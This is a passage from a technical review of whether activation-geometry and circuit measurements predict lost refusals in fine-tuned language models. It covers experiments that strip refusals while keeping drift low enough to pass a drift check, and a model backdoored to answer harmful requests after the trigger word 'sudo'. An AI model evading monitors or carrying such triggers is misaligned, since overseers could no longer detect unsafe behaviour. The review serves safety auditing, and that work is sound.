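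It also helps to estimate a fixed refusal direction on one set of prompts and measure separation on another. The direction partly fits quirks in the original checkpoint's activations on the prompts used to estimate it, which exaggerates that checkpoint's separation on those prompts. The later checkpoint may not share all of these quirks, so it could appear to have lost separation even if it distinguishes new requests just as well.

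## Whether drift predicts loss of safe behaviour

A developer can measure drift from a few dozen prompts without judging any answers. If drift reliably predicted lost refusals, it could replace much slower tests of behaviour. Four studies from 2026 measured both drift and the loss of refusals. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned guard models on harmless data, and Asif and Amiri fine-tuned chat models with a penalty on changes to refusal geometry. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues tried to remove a model's refusals while keeping drift low. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi compared 20 models that others had published.

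| Study | Models | Measure | Behavioural test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Three guard models | CKA and Fisher score | Refusals, counted by keyword | 20 harmful prompts | Measures and refusals all fell to zero in one model, but Fisher score and refusals moved in opposite directions in the other two |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Displacement, averaged over layers | Share of answers a moderation model labelled harmful | 1,000 harmful requests | Harmful answers rose from 12% to 59% at nearly constant drift |
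| Han and Takahashi | 20 checkpoints from four model families | Cosine between refusal directions | Combined score for safety, cyber misuse, over-refusal and general ability | 15 benchmarks with 12,538 prompts | Weak association |
| Asif and Amiri | Llama-3.1-8B | Drift of the refusal subspace | Attack success rate | Six penalty strengths | Drift and attack success fell together |

### Three guard models

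Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Granite Guardian 3.0-2B, LlamaGuard-3-8B and WildGuard on 2,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, then compared each model with its original version. In the table, arrows point from the original model to the fine-tuned one.

| | Granite Guardian | LlamaGuard-3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 85% → 0% | 5% → 15% | 35% → 5% |
| Harmful answers | 0% → 0% | 5% → 10% | 0% → 5% |
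| Neither | 15% → 100% | 90% → 75% | 65% → 90% |
| Fisher score | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 1.01 |
| Distance between class averages | 12.19 → 0.00 | 12.34 → 9.97 | 11.03 → 7.94 |
| CKA with the original | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Displacement in the safety subspace | 48.6 | 46.0 | 17.2 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that CKA and the Fisher score predict safety behaviour more reliably than displacement does, but only one of the three models, Granite Guardian, fits that claim. LlamaGuard-3 and WildGuard have the same CKA, yet refusals rose in one and fell in the other. In both, the Fisher score moved in the opposite direction to refusals. Displacement did no better, since it was smallest in WildGuard.

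For WildGuard, they point instead to the shorter distance between the class averages. That distance fell by 28%, but the spread within the classes fell by about 31%, so the Fisher score rose slightly and the classes probably overlapped no more than before.

They also suggest that fine-tuning left WildGuard's activations intact but disrupted the decision it makes from them. This is hard to reconcile with their set-up, because they measured activations at what they describe as 100% of the model's depth and trained only the attention and MLP matrices, so little or no trained computation came afterwards. More likely, the activations changed in a way that the Fisher score does not measure, such as both classes shifting together. The change could also have appeared only at later positions, as the model wrote its answer.

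The behavioural test is weak too. With only 20 prompts, each answer changes the result by five percentage points, so LlamaGuard-3's apparent gain is a change from one refusal to three. Guard models are built to label requests, but the test searched for refusal keywords. Even before fine-tuning, 90% of LlamaGuard-3's outputs counted as neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. A better test would have counted how many harmful and harmless requests each model labelled correctly.

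WildGuard's decline shows up with a second judge as well as with the keywords. When LlamaGuard-3 was the judge, WildGuard's attack success rate on four larger collections of harmful prompts rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. WildGuard is therefore a counterexample to the idea that a steady Fisher score means steady behaviour.

### Granite Guardian's exact zeros

In the fine-tuned Granite Guardian, the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts were the same to two decimal places. A model that had lost only its ability to recognize harm would still respond differently to a question about ransomware and a factual query, because the two differ in topic and wording. The average cosine similarity between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's was 0.00.

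A final activation vector of all zeros for every prompt would explain all these figures. The distance between the classes would be zero, and software that guards against division by zero would also report zero for the Fisher score, CKA and cosine. A model with such activations couldn't do any task, which is consistent with Hossain and colleagues' description of the actual model's outputs as off-topic and incoherent.

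The training was also fairly mild, at about 190 updates, so a numerical fault during training or measurement is plausible. A test of the fine-tuned model's general ability would help to settle this, but the study reports none. If the model was broken in general, its geometry did collapse along with its refusals, though asking the model a few ordinary questions would have revealed the problem just as well.

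Hossain and colleagues argue instead that guard models concentrate safety in a few directions, which makes them efficient but brittle. Part of their evidence is that, by their measure, 77% of Granite Guardian's displacement lay in the safety subspace. But that figure comes from the damaged model, so it can't show that safety was unusually concentrated before the damage.

They also trained each model with a penalty on displacement within the safety subspace. With this penalty, Granite Guardian kept a refusal rate of 75% and a CKA of 0.98, although its displacement fell only from 48.6 to 30.4. They treat this as their clearest evidence that the arrangement of activations matters more than how far the activations move. But if the model trained without the penalty was broken, the comparison is mainly between a working model and a broken one.

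The recommendation to use CKA and the Fisher score as an early warning goes further than the results. The reported experiments compare original models with finished ones, so they can't show whether geometry changes before behaviour does.

### Removing refusals without much drift

Some defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that a model stays safe if its activations stay close to their original values. Lu and colleagues tested this assumption in May 2026 by training Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples, with a penalty on the distance between its activations and the original model's at every layer. For comparison, they trained the same model on 500 sentiment classification examples without the penalty.

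The harmful training caused less drift than the sentiment training, so a threshold low enough to flag the harmful model would also have flagged the sentiment model. Between steps 120 and 480, average displacement stayed at about 35, while the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%.

The training objective rewarded low drift, which ordinary fine-tuning does not, so the experiment shows that this result is possible, not that it is common. But someone who wanted to pass a drift check could penalize drift in the same way, much as Pruthi and colleagues trained models to produce misleading attention weights.

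The distance between the original and trained weights was no better at predicting the loss of safe behaviour. In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues penalised changes to the weights instead. Between steps 60 and 600, harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance from the original weights fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88. Sentiment training moved the weights further, by more than 2.

They then restricted each weight update to a single random input direction, which they froze before training. All eight random choices produced models that gave harmful answers more than 65% of the time, and the updates were almost perpendicular to one another. Evidently, many unrelated weight changes can remove refusals, so monitoring a single direction in weight space would not reliably detect the loss.

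### Drift at the last layer

Activation geometry mattered much more at the end of the network. In another set of runs, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned on 90% sentiment examples and 10% harmful examples, while keeping the activations for a few harmful requests close to their original values at one layer.

| Where they applied the penalty | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 67.8% |
| Layer 2 | 76.8% |
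| Layer 30 | 55.9% |
| Layer 32, the last | 5.8% |

Even if an activation stays the same at an earlier layer, training can still change the later layers so that they turn it into a harmful answer. The last layer's output only has to be converted into token scores, so if that output hardly changes at the end of the prompt, the first token of the answer can hardly change either.

The penalty also protected against requests that it didn't cover. Even with a single harmful request as the reference, it cut harmful answers to about 6%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to harmful requests clustering at the last layer, where their average squared distance from the reference request was 2.5, compared with 6.8 for benign prompts. The benign prompts all came from the sentiment task, so their format may account for part of the gap.

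Given these results, last-layer drift on harmful requests may predict refusals better than drift averaged over all layers, but Lu and colleagues used it as a training penalty and didn't test it as a predictor. It would also be less informative, because reading the last layer at the end of the prompt is close to reading the first word of the answer and reveals little about which earlier computation has changed.

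*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* argues that limiting how much activations change is not enough to preserve safety, because the altered weights may still produce different outputs on other prompts. The argument relies on an upper bound on the change in a layer's output, but a high bound allows a large change without proving that one occurs. The last-layer penalty also worked on 1,000 unseen requests.

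Drift measured on one set of prompts may still miss changes that appear on others. Lu and colleagues also trained a model to answer harmful requests only when they ended in the word "sudo". Without a defence, 65.7% of its answers were harmful when the trigger was present, compared with 3.2% when it was absent. Such a model's geometry might change little on reference prompts without the trigger, even though the model contains a backdoor.

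### Twenty public checkpoints

Researchers control the data when they fine-tune models in the laboratory, but developers often download models whose training they know little about. Han and Takahashi studied 20 such checkpoints from four families, ranging from Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen3.5-27B. The checkpoints included coding assistants, tool-using models, guard models and models whose makers had deliberately removed refusals.

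For each checkpoint, they computed the cosine between its refusal direction and that of the official instruction-tuned model. They compared this with the checkpoint's average loss on four scores, for safety, cyber misuse, over-refusal and general ability. Across all 20 checkpoints, the rank correlation was at most about 0.3 in absolute value.

The combined loss is a poor test of whether drift predicts lost refusals, because it also counts increased refusals of harmless requests (over-refusal). The Qwen3-1.7B checkpoints lost an average of 20.1 points on over-refusal, but their average safety score improved by 0.7 points.

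Han and Takahashi's tables give separate safety scores for the 12 smaller checkpoints, which allows a more direct comparison. Among the eight from the Llama-3.2-1B family, the rank correlation between direction cosine and safety loss is −0.83, compared with −0.45 for the combined loss. The checkpoints whose refusal directions had turned furthest had generally lost the most safety. Across all 12 checkpoints, the correlation is −0.49.

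| Checkpoint | Direction cosine | Combined loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama) | 0.18 | 14.3 | 14.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B before instruction tuning | 0.40 | 15.5 | 17.5 |
| code-instruct (Llama) | 0.41 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | 0.71 | 0.9 | −18.5 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen) | 0.97 | 13.8 | 13.5 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama) | 0.98 | −3.0 | −6.2 |

The strong correlation among the eight Llama models may arise because three of them never had the official safety training. One is the model from before instruction tuning. In the weight matrix that Han and Takahashi compared, it differs from the instruction-tuned model by 18.3%. Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct differ from the instruction-tuned model by exactly the same amount, so their makers probably started from the earlier model. If so, these three models, which have the lowest cosines, can't show that fine-tuning removed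 the safety training. The correlation among the other five is about −0.6, which could easily be chance.

The Qwen checkpoints show that the cosine can mislead. Qwen3-1.7B-FC, a model for calling software tools, had the lowest cosine of its family, yet its safety score rose by 18.5 points because it refused much more often. Sushi-Coder's direction had hardly moved, but it refused less often and its safety score fell by 13.5 points.

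Some errors come from where the direction is measured. Han and Takahashi computed the direction for Qwen3.5-27B at layer 28. One checkpoint, designed to weaken refusal, differed from the original only in layers 48 to 63, so its direction at layer 28 was unchanged and the cosine was 1.00. For several other checkpoints, using a different layer or different final token positions changed the cosine by about 0.5.

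Noise in the behavioural scores could also hide a real association. Three language models labelled each answer by majority vote. In a check on versions of the tested models with an added safety patch, all three judges agreed on only 22% of the answers. The 20 checkpoints also aren't a random sample, since Han and Takahashi picked them partly for their variety and documentation. Their results are good evidence against using one cosine to decide whether a model is safe to release, but weaker evidence that refusal geometry and safety are unrelated.

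### Training that protects refusal geometry

The most favourable evidence for drift as a predictor comes from Asif and Amiri's RefusalGuard. This method leaves the model's weights frozen and learns small edits to its activations at selected layers. If an edit changes an activation from $h$ to $\tilde h$, the training objective is in essence

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\lVert P(\tilde h-h)\rVert^2,$$

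where $\mathcal L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $P$ projects onto the original refusal subspace and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty ignores any part of an edit that lies outside the subspace, so the model can still learn in those directions.

Asif and Amiri trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with six values of $\lambda$ and measured how far the refusal subspace had turned.

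| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Subspace drift | Attack success rate | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 41% | 78.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 27% | 77.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 17% | 77.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 12% | 77.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 9% | 76.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 7% | 74.9% |

In training without the penalty, drift rose steadily from 0 to 0.31 over 1,000 steps, while the attack success rate rose from 7% to 41%. On its own, this is weak evidence that drift predicts the loss of safe behaviour, because anything that grows during training would appear to predict it.

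The two experiments are more convincing together because similar drift came with similar behaviour, whether short training or the penalty limited how far the subspace moved. After 200 steps without a penalty, drift was 0.13 and the attack success rate was 17%. After full training with $\lambda=0.05$, drift was 0.15 and the attack success rate was also 17%.

The evidence for this relationship comes from one model, and the published figures have no error ranges. The penalty may have preserved refusals partly by limiting how much the model learned from the training data. A comparison with a penalty on a random subspace of the same size would help separate this effect from the protection of refusal geometry.

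The comparison with standard fine-tuning shows a larger difference but is harder to interpret. Asif and Amiri fine-tuned the same model on ten harmful examples using LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weight matrices. Its attack success rate on AdvBench reached 70.5%, compared with 0.9% for RefusalGuard. After training on harmless medical questions, the attack success rate was 35% with LoRA and 4% with RefusalGuard, while accuracy on those questions was 79.2% and 77.5%. LoRA changes weights and RefusalGuard edits activations, so the penalty isn't the only difference between them.

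These results are compatible with Lu and colleagues' findings. A limit on total displacement still allows a small move in the direction that matters most for refusal, whereas RefusalGuard penalises that move directly. RefusalGuard also freezes the later layers, so they can't learn to turn a protected activation into a harmful answer. In Lu and colleagues' experiments the later layers could keep learning, which may be why a penalty in the middle of the network failed. A stable refusal subspace may therefore be much better evidence of safe behaviour under some training methods than under others.

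### Shifts that reveal a trait or a subject

Some measurements include the direction in which activations moved, which the Fisher score and CKA leave out. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) computed directions for character traits such as sycophancy and the tendency to make things up. They took the difference between a model's average activations when it was prompted to show a trait and when it was prompted to avoid it. How far fine-tuning moved a model's activations along a trait's direction correlated strongly with how much more the model displayed that trait.

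This is better evidence for prediction than a general drift score, because the measurement has a sign and tracks a specific behaviour. Shifts towards and away from sycophancy have opposite signs, even though a general drift score could be the same for both. But the researchers built many of the training sets to bring out these traits, which produces larger and clearer shifts than ordinary fine-tuning might. Refusal was also not one of the main traits they studied.

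*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that the shift can also reveal what the training was about. The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the training. For each of the first five token positions, they took the difference between the two models' activations at a middle layer and averaged it over the texts. They translated these averages into vocabulary words and also added them to the model's activations while it generated text.

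One model was trained on risky financial advice. Its activation differences corresponded to words such as "stocks", "options" and "high", and adding the differences to its activations made it offer investment tips when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. Another model developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers, and its differences corresponded to "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

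The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that saw these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

Knowing the subject of the fine-tuning data doesn't establish whether the model is still safe. If the shop fine-tuned its assistant on descriptions of medicines, the difference might well produce medical words whether or not the assistant still refused questions about doses. The method is more useful for deciding what to test next. Someone who found financial words in an unfamiliar model could ask it for investment advice and check the answers.

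The training sets also made the traces unusually easy to read. In most sets, all the examples shared a theme, and the researchers suspect that the models overfitted to it. When the researchers removed the average difference from the activations, the models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, though in some cases the model also learned the intended behaviour less well. Fine-tuning on a broad mixture of conversations may therefore leave no readable trace of a subject, even if it changes how often the model refuses.

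## From a changed measurement to a changed circuit

Suppose the shop fine-tunes its assistant on product descriptions, and the activations for dose questions and harmless questions then lie closer together. Inferring from this that the circuit behind the ban on dose advice has weakened requires several premises, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The difference is larger than ordinary variation | Repeated measurements, including some on harmlessly fine-tuned models |
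| The difference is specific to safety inputs | The same measurement on matched inputs unrelated to safety |
| The measured component helps cause the behaviour in both checkpoints | Ablation or patching in each checkpoint, with random components as a control |
| The change alters behaviour | Full answers from both checkpoints to new requests, and patching between the checkpoints |

The inference also assumes that training did not target the measurement itself. If it did, the measurement may no longer track the behaviour.

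Fine-tuning may move refusal to other heads, so testing the component only in the original checkpoint is not enough. An ablation with little effect is also inconclusive, because self-repair can hide a component's contribution. The behavioural test is still necessary when the measurement is stable, since WildGuard refused less after fine-tuning even though its Fisher score hardly changed.

### The noise floor

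The noise floor is the amount by which a measurement varies when nothing relevant to safety has changed. Four kinds of repetition help to estimate it:

- New samples of prompts show how much the result depends on the particular questions.
- Other chat templates show how much depends on the text around them.
- Repeating the fine-tuning with new random seeds shows how much depends on chance in training.
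- Harmless fine-tunes, with the same settings and amount of data, show how much any further training would have changed the measurement.

Harmless fine-tunes matter most for comparing checkpoints. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained copies of Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks. The table gives the cosine similarity between activations before and after training, then the same comparison for their sparse autoencoder features.

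| Training task | Examples | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

At layer 22, safety training moved the activations least, and its effect on the features was almthe same as that of arithmetic training, so nobody could tell from these scores which model had received safety training. However, Chopra measured each model on texts from its own task, so part of the variation may come from the texts. A safety audit should measure its noise floor using the same safety prompts for every model.

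The number of harmless fine-tunes used for comparison limits how strong the evidence can be. If the audited model were another harmless fine-tune, it would have a $1/(n+1)$ chance of showing the largest change, where $n$ is the number of comparison models. That chance is 17% with five comparison models and 5% with 19.

### False alarms among a thousand heads

If a researcher tests each of the 1,024 attention heads in a model such as Llama-2-7B for a change at the 5% level, about 51 will appear to have changed even if none did, since $0.05\times1{,}024\approx51$. A list of 60 "changed safety heads" would therefore be weak evidence that any head had changed.

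The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each head must reach a p-value of about 0.00005. Some tests shuffle the checkpoint labels to see how large a difference chance can produce. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, so no head could pass. The researcher would need more than 20,000 shuffles.

A milder approach limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

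$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

where $q$ is the chosen rate. It then reports the $k$ heads with the smallest p-values. For $q=10\%$ and 1,024 heads, a list of ten requires the tenth p-value to be at most 0.00098. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls the same rate with a method that compares features with artificial decoys, and reports 129 features at a rate of 10%. It interprets this as at most 10% of the 129 being false, but the guarantee covers the average over many such studies, and any single list may do worse.

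Harmless fine-tunes offer a simpler correction. For each one, the researcher records the largest change in any of the 1,024 heads. With 19 such models, a change in one of the audited model's heads is significant at the 5% level for the whole model if it exceeds all 19 maximums. This method accounts for the number of heads and works even when their changes are correlated.

### Random models as a baseline

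In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and ran an analysis that was common at the time. The analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem.

The paper gives an example using a BERT model with random weights, which had learned nothing. On 300 film reviews, several directions in the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests removes the correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, because even a random network's activations carry some information about which words a text contains, and a probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews.

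The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on a network of the same design with random weights and report only what the trained network adds. For probes, this eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. But random weights are a weak control for an audit of two checkpoints, because both have been trained extensively. They can reveal that a method finds "safety features" even in untrained networks, but showing that this particular training changed something unusual also requires a comparison with harmless fine-tunes.

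If two separate pathways can each produce a refusal, two different circuits may explain the same data equally well, and testing more prompts won't distinguish between them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes this problem and warns that relying on one unstable estimate of a circuit can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. An auditor who finds a different circuit in the new checkpoint should therefore repeat the search on the old checkpoint with new prompts, to see whether the same circuit turns up again.

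### Patching from one checkpoint into another

Ordinary patching uses one model and two inputs, such as the "bomb" and "model" prompts. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes this from patching between models, where the input stays the same and the activation comes from the other checkpoint. If $m$ is a refusal score, such as the gap between the model's scores for tokens that open a refusal and tokens that open an answer, the effect of a patch from the old checkpoint into the new one is

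$$\text{effect}=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{new}}}{m_{\text{old}}-m_{\text{new}}}.$$

Suppose the old checkpoint scores 6, the new one scores −2 and a patch raises the new one to 4. The patch has recovered 6 of the 8 points lost, an effect of $6/8=0.75$. Both the scores and the measured effect can depend on the set-up. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the metric or how inputs are corrupted could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter.

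The patch is only meaningful if the receiving checkpoint can use the activation as the donor did. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which fine-tuning changes only a few components. Patching those components reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly, because the others do the same computation on the same inputs. Most fine-tuning changes many components a little, so a small patch gives only an approximation. If training had rotated the residual stream, even an intact refusal signal would arrive in the wrong coordinates. Two checkpoints from the same starting point usually remain close enough for patching to work, but the auditor should confirm that the patched model still answers harmless questions normally. *Representational Inertia* (2026) tests compatibility directly by checking whether a fine-tuned model can process its base model's activations and behave like the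 base model again.

Patching between checkpoints can show that a measured change explains little of the change in a model's behavior. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying a fine-tuned model's coordinates in the planes whose geometry the researchers had studied raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying instead along a small number of directions in which the two models' activations differed raised it to 73.0%, so most of the change that improved accuracy lay outside the measured geometry.

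In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the method to lost refusals. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 refusals, which lowered its attack success rate to 0%. They then trained it on 100 everyday instructions, which raised the rate to 59.6%. Copying the safe checkpoint's last-layer activation into the weakened checkpoint restored 96.9% of the refusal score, and copying in the other direction made the safe checkpoint's score negative. They conclude that the last layer is the main cause of the change.

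That doesn't follow, because everything the model has computed for its next token passes through this activation, so the patch would have worked whichever layer had done the damage. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, within a single model, replacing the whole state just before the output has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. Only a normalisation step and the matrix that produces the token scores come after this point, and small differences in them between checkpoints could explain the missing 3.1%. Copying only what the last layer adds to the residual stream would be a fairer test.

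Guo and colleagues have other evidence for the last layer. They measured how strongly small weight changes there would affect the model's answers, and this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. The comparison helps test whether a change is specific to safety, but the two figures come from different pairs of checkpoints, one trained to refuse and one trained on science questions. The damage was also less specific to safety than the comparison suggests, because fine-tuning on the same 100 instructions cut the safe model's accuracy on MMLU from 63.1% to 47.2%.

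### Patches that work through an idle pathway

A patch can change behaviour through a route that the model never uses on its own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network small enough to check by hand. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values and combines them into an output:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x.$$

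The output ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ would affect it but is always 0, so only $h_3$ determines the output. If we patch the run with $x=1$ from the run with $x=5$, but only along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes $2\cdot2+1=5$, the same as for $x=5$.

The patch succeeded without changing $h_3$. The runs differ in $h_1$, which has no effect on the output, and the patch used that difference to activate $h_2$, which is normally inactive. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the network stores its input in this direction.

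Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using the task about John and Mary in the shop. They trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP so that patching along it would make the model choose the wrong name. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

| What they patched | Reduction in the preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
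| Same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| Same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 127.5% |

At least three quarters of the dimensions in the MLP's hidden activations have no effect on the next matrix's output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions, most of its effect vanished, as one would expect if the patch had activated an idle pathway. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, so they regard it as one the model uses. Other researchers dispute the interpretation of the MLP result. Whether a pathway in the toy network counts as idle also depends on the choice of coordinates.

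Tanyel and Ayvaz give a more general reason for caution. The effects of perpendicular parts of an activation approximately add up to the effect of the whole. If patching the whole changes a score by 10 and patching one part changes it by 14, the rest must change it by about −4. The part's larger effect doesn't mean that it isolates the concept better. Training a direction to have the greatest effect favours parts like this. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way on film reviews moved the output three times as far as the whole state did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that the direction had to match the whole state's effect, most of the excess disappeared.

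By that standard, even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has an inflated effect, since patching it gives 140.7% and patching the whole state gives 123.6%. The direction may still be part of the real mechanism, but the search accounts for part of its measured effect. An audit is safest if it patches whole head outputs before learned directions and reports the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. *Position* (2026) adds that a patch effect doesn't show that the tested pathway is the only one or that the circuit is complete.

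### Inherited circuits

Models with a common ancestor can share components for that reason alone, so finding the same circuit in two checkpoints doesn't show that safety has survived fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring safety heads in Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b, which both come from Llama-2-7b, and found considerable overlap. Two random sets of ten from 1,024 heads would share only 0.1 heads on average, so chance can't explain the overlap. But the score isn't specific to refusal, so the shared heads might be ones that are important to the model in general.

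They also put the base model's attention parameters into the chat model, leaving everything else unchanged, and the hybrid was nearly as safe as the chat model. Safety training had apparently relied on attention the base model already had and made its essential changes elsewhere, so comparing attention parameters before and after that training would have missed most of the important changes. Other abilities seem to develop in the same way. *Representational Inertia* cites a 2024 patching study by Prakash and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism for tracking entities instead of replacing it.

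An inherited circuit can also fail in new ways. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, June 2026) compared Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a security model built on Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both models had to classify scripts in PowerShell, a Windows command language, as malicious or benign. Each of the 293 malicious scripts had a benign partner that contained the same suspicious commands.

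In Foundation-Sec, a head in the first layer passes a signal to a few heads in layer 12. Patching this route cut the average score gap in favour of "malicious" from 4.71 to 1.10 and changed the verdict in 87 of the 293 pairs. This weakening of the malicious verdict is closer to evidence that the route is necessary, though Fetterman presents patching as a test of whether it is sufficient. Llama has the same early head and also relies on layer 12, but more of its heads in that layer are involved.

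On 74 pairs of ordinary scripts, Foundation-Sec was right every time and Llama was right 95.3% of the time. Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts without changing what they did, and Llama was more accurate than Foundation-Sec on the rewritten scripts.

| Kind of rewriting | Missed by Foundation-Sec | Missed by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Direct substitutions, such as a command's short name | 6 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
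| Commands assembled while the script runs | 4 of 46 | 0 of 46 |
| Changes of upper and lower case | 9 of 63 | 0 of 63 |

Replacing the command `Invoke-WebRequest` with its short name `iwr` made Foundation-Sec misclassify all four scripts. The layer-12 heads still responded to the malicious content, but MLPs before layer 13 reversed the effect of their signal. An audit that checked only those heads would have found the circuit intact.

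The cause of the failure is less certain. Foundation-Sec was built from the Llama base model, not the instruction-tuned version in the comparison, so the two differ in instruction tuning as well as security training. Llama's initial margin in favour of "malicious" is also larger, averaging 8.15 against 3.75 for Foundation-Sec, which makes its classifications harder to change. Rewriting benign scripts as well would show whether Llama is more robust or just more likely to label any script malicious.

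Fetterman proposes an early-warning test that takes little work. It replaces the embeddings of a suspicious command with an average embedding in both models and measures how the malicious score changes. For `Invoke-WebRequest`, the score fell by 1.60 in Llama but rose by 1.13 in Foundation-Sec, a reversal that pointed to the weakness before any rewriting. No other type of command showed as clear a reversal, yet other types accounted for 15 of the 19 misses. The test can suggest where to look first, but it can't rule out weaknesses on the commands it doesn't flag.

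### An audit from prompts to verdict

All numbers in this example audit are invented. The shop has fine-tuned a model with 1,024 heads on 2,000 descriptions of medicines, using only the ordinary training loss. It wants to know whether the circuit that makes the model refuse questions about doses has changed.

The shop writes 400 pairs of questions. One question in each pair asks about the dose of a medicine and the other asks whether the same medicine is in stock. The two questions have the same system prompt, template and final punctuation, and are about the same length. The shop uses 200 pairs to choose a layer, a refusal direction and candidate heads, and uses the other 200 to measure the results.

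Before looking at the new model, it writes down what would count as a weakened circuit. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for fixing such thresholds in advance, because a claim that misses its threshold then can't quietly turn into a weaker one. The shop requires three results:

- The separation between dose and stock questions falls further than in any harmless fine-tune.
- Refusals of dose questions fall by at least five percentage points.
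- Restoring the candidate heads' old outputs brings back at least half of the lost refusals.

To estimate the noise floor, the shop trains 19 more copies of the original model on descriptions of household goods, with the same settings but different seeds and samples. In the first 200 pairs, four heads in layers 12 to 14 change their contribution along the refusal direction by more than any head does in any of the 19 copies. The shop then examines the other 200 pairs.

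| Invented result | Original model | Fine-tuned model | 19 harmless fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation, dose and stock questions | 8.0 | 5.1 | 7.3 to 8.4 |
| Separation, delivery and returns questions | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.7 to 6.2 |
| Dose questions refused | 96% | 71% | 93% to 98% |
| Stock questions refused | 2% | 2% | 1% to 3% |
| Dose questions refused when the four heads' outputs come from the stock question | 40% | 38% | Not tested |

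The separation fell by much more than the noise floor. The separation between delivery and returns questions, measured along their own difference in means, hardly changed, so the model hadn't simply become worse at telling questions apart. Patching the four heads from the stock question greatly reduced refusals in both checkpoints, while patching four random heads from the same layers changed the refusal rate by at most three points. The four heads therefore help cause refusal both before and after fine-tuning.

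Next, the shop copies the four heads' outputs from the original model into the fine-tuned one as it reads the same dose questions. This raises refusals from 71% to 89%, restoring 18 of the 25 lost points. The reverse patch lowers the original model's refusals from 96% to 79%. Copying the whole residual stream after layer 14, at the same positions, restores 22 points. This is more than the heads restore alone, so there is no sign that the head patch overstates their effect. The patched model also answers stock questions as usual.

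Three repeats of the medicine fine-tuning with new seeds give refusal rates between 66% and 74%, so the drop in refusals is not specific to one training run. On 200 harmful requests about other subjects, the refusal rate falls from 98% to 97%.

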